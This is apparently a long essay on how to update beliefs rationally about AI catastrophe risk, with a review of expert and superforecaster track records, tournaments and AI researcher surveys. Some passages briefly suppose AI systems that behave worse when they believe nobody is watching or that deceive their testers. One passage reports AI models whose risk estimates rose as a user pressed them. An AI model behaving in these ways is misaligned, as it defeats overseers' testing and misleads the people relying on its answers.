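*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains that a rational person can sometimes predict which way her credence will move. Her current credence only has to equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by their probability, so a likely small change in one direction can balance an unlikely large one in the other. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, can be 99% sure that her credence will rise to 100%, with a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.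 Questions about whether something will happen by a certain date often work this way. Each day that passes without it lowers the probability a little, so a forecast that falls from 10% to 9% to 8% may be rational.

A predictable change in credence can even lead away from what a person thinks is true. Carlsmith gives an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A traveller in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill her, so her credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so after the first mile. She is 80% sure that she will see no sign and that her credence in dying will then rise to 10%, although she expects to survive.

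The rise has to be small because it is so likely. If it has an 80% chance of happening, the bound limits it to a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which is exactly the rise from 8% to 10%. If the traveller passes the place where the sign would have been and raises her estimate to 50%, the missing sign can't be the reason. Either she has learned something about the size of the waterfall, or she never believed her 10%.

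Someone who thinks that very capable AI is likely and carries a small risk should likewise expect her worry to rise gradually as the technology improves, then fall once people have lived with it safely. She should expect this pattern only if evidence about the size of the danger comes late. If a large danger would show early signs, their absence should reassure her. Carlsmith remembers overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern about AI but only theoretical ones for comfort. The averaging rule doesn't allow this, because if a failed safety test would raise a person's credence in disaster, a passed test must lower it.

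In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that people usually worry less about a risk once they understand it better. A person who first hears of a plausible threat to humanity might reasonably give a 10% credence to its being a major one. If researchers then settle the matter, she has a 90% chance of ending up less worried. He thinks 10% might have been reasonable in the 1960s or 70s for someone who had just learned that serious people feared overpopulation, which turned out not to be a major risk of this kind.

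Climate researchers can use tested models and records of past temperature changes. People who study AI risk have to rely much more on analogies and abstract arguments, so they have had less chance to find reassuring evidence. The threats people fear most may therefore be the hardest to analyse, even if they are no more dangerous than the rest.

The fear may still be rational. Garfinkel compares two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays. One has a model number, so a player can call the manufacturer and will probably learn that it never pays. The other has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%, which makes it the better one to play. A commenter objected that 10% is too high a starting point, because if inspection lowers the probability of 99 out of 100 frightening ideas to 1% and confirms the last one, the starting probability should be about 2%. Garfinkel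 replied that he meant only the few most plausible threats, and that he would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybees.

The river and slot machine examples are compatible because they describe different kinds of evidence. News that AI is improving is like evidence that the river has a waterfall, and it can justify a small, predictable rise in worry. Research into whether people can control such systems is like evidence of the waterfall's size, and anyone who thinks the danger is probably small should expect that research to reassure them.

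### What a gut feeling can tell you

A feeling has a likelihood ratio, just as an expert's statement does. Many people feel uneasy the first time they encounter a machine that talks fluently, and they would feel uneasy even if such machines were harmless, so that feeling has a ratio close to 1.

Carlsmith asks himself whether he would have predicted what he has just seen. In 2022 a friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and Carlsmith didn't doubt it. Some months later, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. When he saw a picture of the town, he felt himself taking more seriously the idea that he was in a simulation too. But he would already have given a very high probability to seeing such a thing eventually, so he had learned almost nothing. His gut was reacting to a vivid picture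 of something he already believed.

Familiarity can mislead people in the other direction, toward too little concern. When an AI system does something they once found alarming, their daily lives are still the same, so they feel that it can't be what they were afraid of. Sometimes they are right, since machines that beat people at chess turned out to mean less than many had expected. But they need a reason other than familiarity, because people get used to dangerous things as well as harmless ones.

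Some gut feelings deserve more weight. A person who is really surprised by an event had given it a low probability, even if she never put a number on it. An engineer who reads a system's logs every day may feel uneasy before she can say what has changed, and she has had the kind of practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein required for trusting intuition.

Seeing something up close can also correct an estimate that was too abstract. Carlsmith says he would trust a soldier to know what a casualty is, though a journalist may have the right casualty figures. In this case the feeling may show a person that she left something out when she thought about what war would be like, but it gives her no new evidence about how likely a war is.

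### The nervous flyer

The averaging rule seems wrong for a woman who is afraid of flying. She knows that once she is on the plane, her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply. If her current estimate must match the one she expects to have then, she should raise it now, which is absurd.

Philosophers call the rule Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen proposed. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs states it as the requirement that an agent's current credence in a claim equal her expected future credence in it. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that his critics mostly used cases like that of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would derange him. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find the principle implausible as a general requirement. Spohn (2023) keeps the sensible part, which is to treat your later self as an expert when she is better informed, but not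 when she is forgetful, drugged or prejudiced. So the rule covers the credences a person expects to reach by learning something.

It is unclear whether fear of a future AI system is more like learning or more like a phobia. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have more data, and would defer to that self just as readily if it turned out to be calmer. But getting closer to something doesn't necessarily provide more data about it. A nervous flyer learns nothing about aircraft by boarding one, and many safe landings have shown her that her fear is a poor guide. Nobody has a similar record for fear of very powerful AI.

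Someone who expects to be more afraid once the technology arrives can ask what she will know then that she doesn't know now. If she might learn a new fact, such as that the system deceived its testers, she should take that possibility into account today, weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If the only difference is that the technology will be in front of her, the fear she expects to feel shouldn't raise her credence. Carlsmith was right to revise his 5% estimate if picturing the machines reminded him of reasons he had underweighted, but not if it only frightened him.

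### Numbers nobody meant

The bound is strictest for very small probabilities, which people often make up. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, and when her questioner scoffs, one in 10^40. Her estimate rose by a factor of ten billion in a few seconds, and under the bound she should have given such a rise at most a one in ten billion chance. She gave a number because her questioner insisted on one, and she changed it without receiving overwhelming evidence about potatoes.

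The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk from AI at one in five million. Taken literally, this allowed at most a one in 50,000 chance that he would ever raise his estimate to 1%. He has since called the figure too generous, and he doubts that anyone is in a position to estimate the risk sensibly, so it would be unfair to treat his number like an insurer's. But a sceptic who thinks an impressive demonstration is quite possible, and who would raise their estimate to 1% after seeing one, should not put the risk at a few in a million today.

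She also shouldn't stick to an old number for the sake of consistency. If she now has good reasons for 20%, it doesn't matter that her earlier self would have thought the change almost impossible, and Carlsmith recommends just saying "oops".

### A test for moods

Carlsmith admits that his worry goes up and down. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for disaster sounds absurdly specific. Grace suggested to him that a person may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, with different parts coming up on different days.

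*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a way to measure whether a person's credence changes too much. Movement is the sum of the squares of all the changes in her credence. Her uncertainty at a credence p is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If she updates rationally, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average.

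To prove this, let p be her credence now and q her credence after the next piece of evidence. The average of q is p by the averaging rule, so the average squared change is the average of q² minus p². Her uncertainty is p − p² now and will on average be p minus the average of q². It therefore falls on average by the same amount, the average of q² minus p².

At 10%, her uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Her squared movements should therefore sum to 0.09 on average if she eventually learns the answer, and to less if she doesn't. Moving from 10% to 30% adds 0.2², or 0.04. Two round trips add 0.16 and leave her as uncertain as when she started. A one-point change adds only 0.0001, so it takes 900 of them to reach 0.09. This supports the claim in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that such changes in most weeks need not be mere emotion.

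Movement of 0.16 in a single series is a warning sign but not proof, because 0.09 is only an average and the news may have pointed one way and then the other. A rational person at 10% has at most a 1 in 3 chance of reaching 30%, and from there at most a 7 in 9 chance of falling back to 10%. The chance of making both round trips is therefore at most about 7%. That should make her suspicious, but it will happen to some people who update rationally. Under Augenblick and Rabin's very conservative cutoff, which holds for any pattern of news, a single series that starts at 10% would need movement above 1.64 before one could reject rational updating at the usual 5% level.

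The test is more useful on many questions at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in market data that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A reader who follows AI news every day gets mostly weak evidence, so she should expect to move too much. But the test won't catch a person who ignores all the news on a single question, because one series of forecasts with hardly any movement is never enough to show that someone is updating wrongly.

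### Warnings that did not come true

Quiet periods are evidence too, but people often infer too much from a failed warning. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of the war in Ukraine. Some people warned that Russia might respond to new Western weapons with a nuclear strike. Ukraine received several new types, no strike followed, and commentators declared the warnings refuted.

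Suppose that under one theory each new weapon delivered carries a 2% risk of a strike, and under another it carries none. A person who starts with even odds sees three deliveries and no strike. The chance of that was 0.98³, or about 94%, under the first theory and 100% under the second, so her credence in the first theory should fall only to about 48.5%. She should lose more trust in someone whose warning failed if that person had claimed a higher risk.

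| Risk claimed for each step | Credence in the warning theory after three quiet steps |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

Alexander also imagines a doctor who objects when a patient takes 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. Nothing happens, so the patient laughs at the next warning, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never said that any particular dose would kill, and the risk grew with each larger dose. Alexander thinks that warnings about ever larger AI models are like this, because at some level of ability AI must become dangerous. He contrasts these warnings with those of a pundit who predicts at every election that the winners will abolish democracy. That risk doesn't grow with each election, so she should lose trust if she keeps claiming it is high.

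His arithmetic is right, but people who give bad warnings can use his argument as easily as people who give good ones. After fifty quiet steps, the probability of the theory of a 2% risk should fall to about 27%, so repeated failures do eventually count. A sceptic about AI may also deny that the danger grows with each model, which is the point in dispute. Few people who give warnings state a probability. Someone who sounded certain can say afterwards that she only meant 2%, and unless she wrote a figure down, nobody can tell how much less to trust her.

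### Noah Smith changes his mind

Early in 2026 the economist Noah Smith said he had become much more worried about AI. Shapira, who interviewed him in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, says Smith had put the risk of extinction at 0.1% in December. Smith thought he might have said 1% for a collapse of civilisation. He now put the risk of extinction or collapse at about 10%. The fair comparison is between the 1% and the 10%, and by the bound, he should beforehand have given at most a 10% chance to a tenfold rise.

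Smith distinguishes this change from a passing mood. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he explains that a post from a few days earlier had sounded gloomy because his rabbit was ill and he was in a bad mood. He says he now fears catastrophe more because in 2023 he had not foreseen that language models would learn to write and run software on their own. He told Shapira that he had focused on a godlike machine that turns against humanity and had neglected an obedient one that does whatever a malicious person asks, such as designing a virus.

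He also said that his estimate would have risen in December if Shapira had described today's AI agents to him when they spoke. By the averaging rule, if he had thought such agents were 50% likely, and seeing them would have raised his estimate to 10%, his estimate should already have been at least 5%. His 1% could be right only if he thought such agents were at most 10% likely. It seems more plausible that he hadn't considered the possibility, in which case much of the rise corrects an old mistake. Readers who had already thought about people misusing obedient AI should raise their estimates much less than he did.

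Smith's figure of 10% is less well supported than the reasons he gives for it. He says he questioned several AI models, which began at about 1.5%, and "badgered" them with further considerations until they reached 10%. Their answers would not go higher, which he took as a sign that the figure was about right. But pressure in one direction would probably have raised their answers whether or not the danger was real. He also noticed that forecasters' estimates in a 2023 study clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that people had better act as if the second group were right. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely the disaster is.

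Smith does better at saying in advance what would change his mind, though he doesn't say by how much. Evidence that deadly viruses will remain very hard to engineer would lower his estimate, as would evidence that it is hard to make AI agents ignore their safeguards. A new way for AI to kill people would raise it. He feels safer when he sees AI agents go off course, because they are then less useful to a malicious person and their failures give society early warning. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would take the same incident as bad news.

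### Writing it down first

The newspaper reader can also write down the amounts. Suppose she puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5%. She thinks the risk depends a lot on whether AI systems that behave well under supervision still do so when there are signs that nobody is watching. She picks a date a year away, decides whose tests she would trust, and fills in a table before seeing any results.

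| What the tests show | Chance | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Systems behave worse unwatched, and developers can't correct it | 20% | 10% |
| Systems behave worse unwatched, but developers correct it | 40% | 5% |
| Systems behave equally well | 40% | 2.5% |

In her first draft she put 5% in the last row, because good behaviour didn't seem informative. But then the three rows averaged 6%, which contradicted her present 5%. She had to either raise her credence immediately or let a good result lower it, and she chose the second. She also checked her 5% on several days, so that it wouldn't depend on her mood when she drew up the table.

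She makes a similar list for testimony, naming a few experts whose opinions she would want and writing down how much she would change her view if each of them became more or less worried. Because she chooses the names now, her view will depend less on whom journalists decide to quote.

When the results come in, she compares her reaction with the table. Suppose the first row comes true and she feels the risk is now 30% instead of the 10% she wrote down. She looks for something else she has learned since making the table, and if she finds it, she adds it with her reasons. If her only reason is that the danger feels more real, she stays near 10%. If she decides the table was badly thought out, she replaces it and records her mistake, so that she doesn't later count the whole rise as new evidence.

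## How past expert predictions have fared

Like MacAskill's list of false alarms, a collection of experts' famous mistakes can't show how often experts are wrong. People remember those predictions because they failed, and successful ones are easier to forget because they describe a world that everyone now takes for granted. The famous mistakes are therefore a poor reason to ignore forecasts altogether, though people often quote them as one.

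Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists has become a standard example of an expert prediction about AI. A young doctor recalls in The New Republic that Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than when he made that prediction. A job board listed about 4,333 openings in March 2026, and employers took 130 days on average to fill one. Average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all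 occupations.

Hospitals did adopt AI to read scans, but radiologists also consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. The software frees them for this work. It has also made scans cheaper and faster, which partly explains why caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

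Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, also separates the prediction from the advice to stop training radiologists. This defence is only partly convincing, because the advice made sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. The doctor in The New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

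Hinton's failed prediction is weak evidence about experts in general. Finding out how often experts are right requires collecting predictions without regard to how they turned out.

### Political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected some 27,000 forecasts from them over about two decades. The experts typically gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

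Tetlock measured experts' calibration, or whether things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. He also measured their discrimination, or whether they give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A useful forecaster needs both. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

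On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three answers the same probability, and simple statistical rules that extended past trends beat them. Specialists were hardly better at forecasting events in their own field than well-read experts from other fields. Tetlock later objected to taking this as proof that experts know nothing. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner explain that the experts beat chance on questions about the near future, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for events about five years away.

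Tetlock found that "foxes", experts who combine many smaller ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field. Experts the media often consulted were also more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Newspaper readers therefore probably hear from worse forecasters than they would if reporters chose experts at random, because confident experts with one big idea are easy to quote.

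Technology may be more predictable than politics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) points out that individual breakthroughs are hard to foresee, but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular. AI experts could use similar trends to predict what machines will be able to do, but Hinton could not have used them to predict how Medicare would pay for scans.

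### Predictions about AI and the distant future

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Most of the predicted dates had not yet come, so they couldn't score those predictions and looked for patterns instead. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

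The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person reached their prediction, and they agreed with her correction. AI Impacts also sorted the same people by occupation. Those who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This may be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

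The pattern of 15 to 25 years is also weaker evidence than it looks that many people chose dates far enough away that nobody would soon prove them wrong. The data include only people who published a date, and someone who thought AI was two centuries away had little reason to publish one. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2016, concluded that excitement about AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how extreme predictions were even in that period.

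Two reviews of futurists' predictions in 2022 reached opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect several hundred predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and to judge which had come true. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst, and Karnofsky concluded that the record of futurists seemed "fine". The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by well-known futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and Michio Kaku, and judged that most of the futurists he could score had been right no more than about 10% of the time. He also thought that Arb had graded too generously. The people who did well in his sample tended to know one field in depth and to learn from their earlier mistakes.

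They could disagree this much partly because the predictions were vague and the writers gave no probabilities. Clarke has died, so nobody can ask him how sure he was. A score of 50% would be impressive if each prediction had looked 10% likely when the author made it, but poor if each had looked 80% likely.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute avoided these problems by asking for probabilities on precisely worded questions. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the full report, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general.

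The tournament asked the superforecasters about the year 2100, but they had earned their title on questions about the much nearer future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

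*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how superforecasters and experts made forecasts on 59 questions. Participants first answered alone, then debated online in groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the questions.

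Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers couldn't simply pay for correct predictions of extinction, because nobody could collect the prize. They instead paid for things such as persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of smaller events that might come before a disaster, and good guesses about what other participants would answer. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

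The median forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, with those for AI, were as follows.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of debate hardly moved either group. Scott Alexander, who had put extinction from AI at 33%, lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results, which cut his odds of extinction by a factor of at most about 2. He would have lowered his estimate further, but he found the sceptics' arguments weak when one participant described them.

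That participant, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, also doubted the experts. He met only a small fraction of them, but noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Commenters on the institute's announcement raised other doubts. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, but only 19% of the superforecasters did. So the 3% is the view of a particular group of volunteers, and surveys of AI researchers are a better guide to what that profession thinks.

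The answer format may also matter. When the organisers asked members of the public about the risk of extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in a million", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thinks the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. He may be right, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the roughly eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

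*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who were best at guessing other people's answers gave lower probabilities of disaster, and that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. This error may be a sign of poor judgment in general. But someone who knows exactly what her colleagues believe about AI may still share their mistakes.

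### How the short-range forecasts turned out

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in September 2025, compares the tournament's forecasts with what happened. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. (The institute gets 172 by counting the parts of the tournament's 59 questions separately.)

Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

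| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, a ratio of about 3.7. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so multiplying their ratios counts one surprise several times. The product, about 65, would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but the fair ratio is probably much closer to 4.

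On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. People who study a technology may simply tend to expect a lot from it.

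Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

The typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. They would do badly in a year when a trend broke, which is when people most want a forecaster. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to do slightly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend.

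The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, so it compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. These results don't support dismissing the 3% because superforecasters have better records, or the 0.38% because superforecasters were wrong about the olympiad gold.

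If 38 mostly easy questions barely separate good forecasters from very good ones, the scores are weak evidence of how the two groups differ on anything else. So this result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods.

### Later forecasts about AI

Forecasters outside the tournament also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters on the platform Hypermind predict scores on several AI tests. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of the MATH problems by mid-2022, but it solved about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews this work, which continued until 2023. Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts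 and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it uses to ask AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters new questions every month. In the panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the great majority of the forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders predict.

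*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports that the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. A typical expert therefore gives AGI by 2050 a chance of roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), although the date alone would suggest 50%.

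These forecasts may again be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

It also matters what the panel was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording, including in *Introducing LEAP*.

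The most recent comparison, in Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), covers the 18 months to October 2026. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that a reader would have forecast well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

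Todd includes his own forecasts from March 2025, which also underestimated progress. His comparison is less systematic than the institute's, and he had already argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he had some reason to welcome this result. The comparison also covers one short period of rapid progress, in which anyone who expected rapid progress would look accurate. But its result matches those of two earlier contests that used different forecasters and questions. Readers should probably adjust superforecasters' estimates of what AI will be able to do next year towards faster progress, but these results give them no reason to adjust estimates of how many radiologists will lose their jobs.

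### Forecasts of danger

Forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how dangerous it is. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or 1% if AGI exists by 2070. Even if the superforecasters had been certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate would have been well below the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts was about what happens once AGI exists, and the test scores are not evidence about that.

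Faster progress could still matter because, as Alexander points out, it would leave people less time to learn to control AGI. AGI in 2030 could therefore be more dangerous than AGI in 2069, although the 1% covers both. A reader who accepts this should raise her estimate somewhat when progress is faster than expected. How much she should raise it depends on how hard she thinks AGI is to control, and no forecasting contest has tested anyone's judgment of that.

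No one has yet scored a long-range forecast of catastrophe, and waiting will provide little evidence about which forecasters to trust. Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without being wiped out by AI. The superforecasters gave that a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters' figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then have 50.7% confidence in the superforecasters' figure, up from 50%. To reach 90%, she would need to see about 82 independent worlds survive the century.

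Better scores on short-term questions won't show whether long-range forecasts are accurate either. In September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal forecasting competition on Metaculus for the first time, and an analysis by the institute in July suggested that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. But those scores came from questions that people could soon check, so an AI system's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is still as untested as anyone else's.

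The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1. That question is about AI's abilities, while Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks the expert panel more directly about harm. It covers a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, but also smaller harmful events involving AI, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The answers to those questions could give forecasters their first real record on the harm AI does.

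## What surveys of experts can show

The experts in the forecasting tournament were a small group of volunteers, and the ones in newspapers are people journalists chose. Everyone on a survey's list gets the same question, including researchers who would never sign an open letter or give an interview. The results also show how widely their answers vary. A reader who has heard only from Hubinger and LeCun can't tell whether each speaks for half the profession or nearly everyone else is somewhere between them.

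### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts sent surveys to large numbers of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, rather than running a monthly panel like the Forecasting Research Institute's. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 survey, they offered to pay every author they could reach from five leading AI conferences and a journal to take part. About 15%, or 2,778 people, did.

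Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50% chance of feasibility by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier.

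AI Impacts collected responses to its next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents were left. Their forecast date was 2042, five years earlier than the date from the 2023 survey.

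Researchers have also moved their dates later. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and found that the combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The big move towards earlier dates came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the period in which ChatGPT was released.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answers were much later.

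| Survey | Even chance that machines can do all tasks | Even chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap of 56 years or more between the forecasts for tasks and for jobs is hard to make sense of, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so no individual had to contradict herself, but two random groups from the same profession shouldn't differ that much about nearly the same event.

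Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that seems almost impossible to automate may well predict a later date for full automation.

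Forecasts also depend on whether respondents have to estimate a year or a probability. In the 2023 survey, they expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years when given a probability and asked for the year, but in 34 years when given years and asked for probabilities. The published estimate of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

Both gaps are much larger than the five-year change between the last two surveys. That change may still be real, because AI Impacts asks almost the same questions each time and the wording should distort both results in about the same way. Readers can therefore trust the direction of the change more than either date.

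### Different questions about extinction

In 2023 each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. Nearly everyone also had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What people estimated in 2023 | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 47% |
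| People's inability to control AI causes such an outcome | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes such an outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, for example extinction | 5% | 38% |

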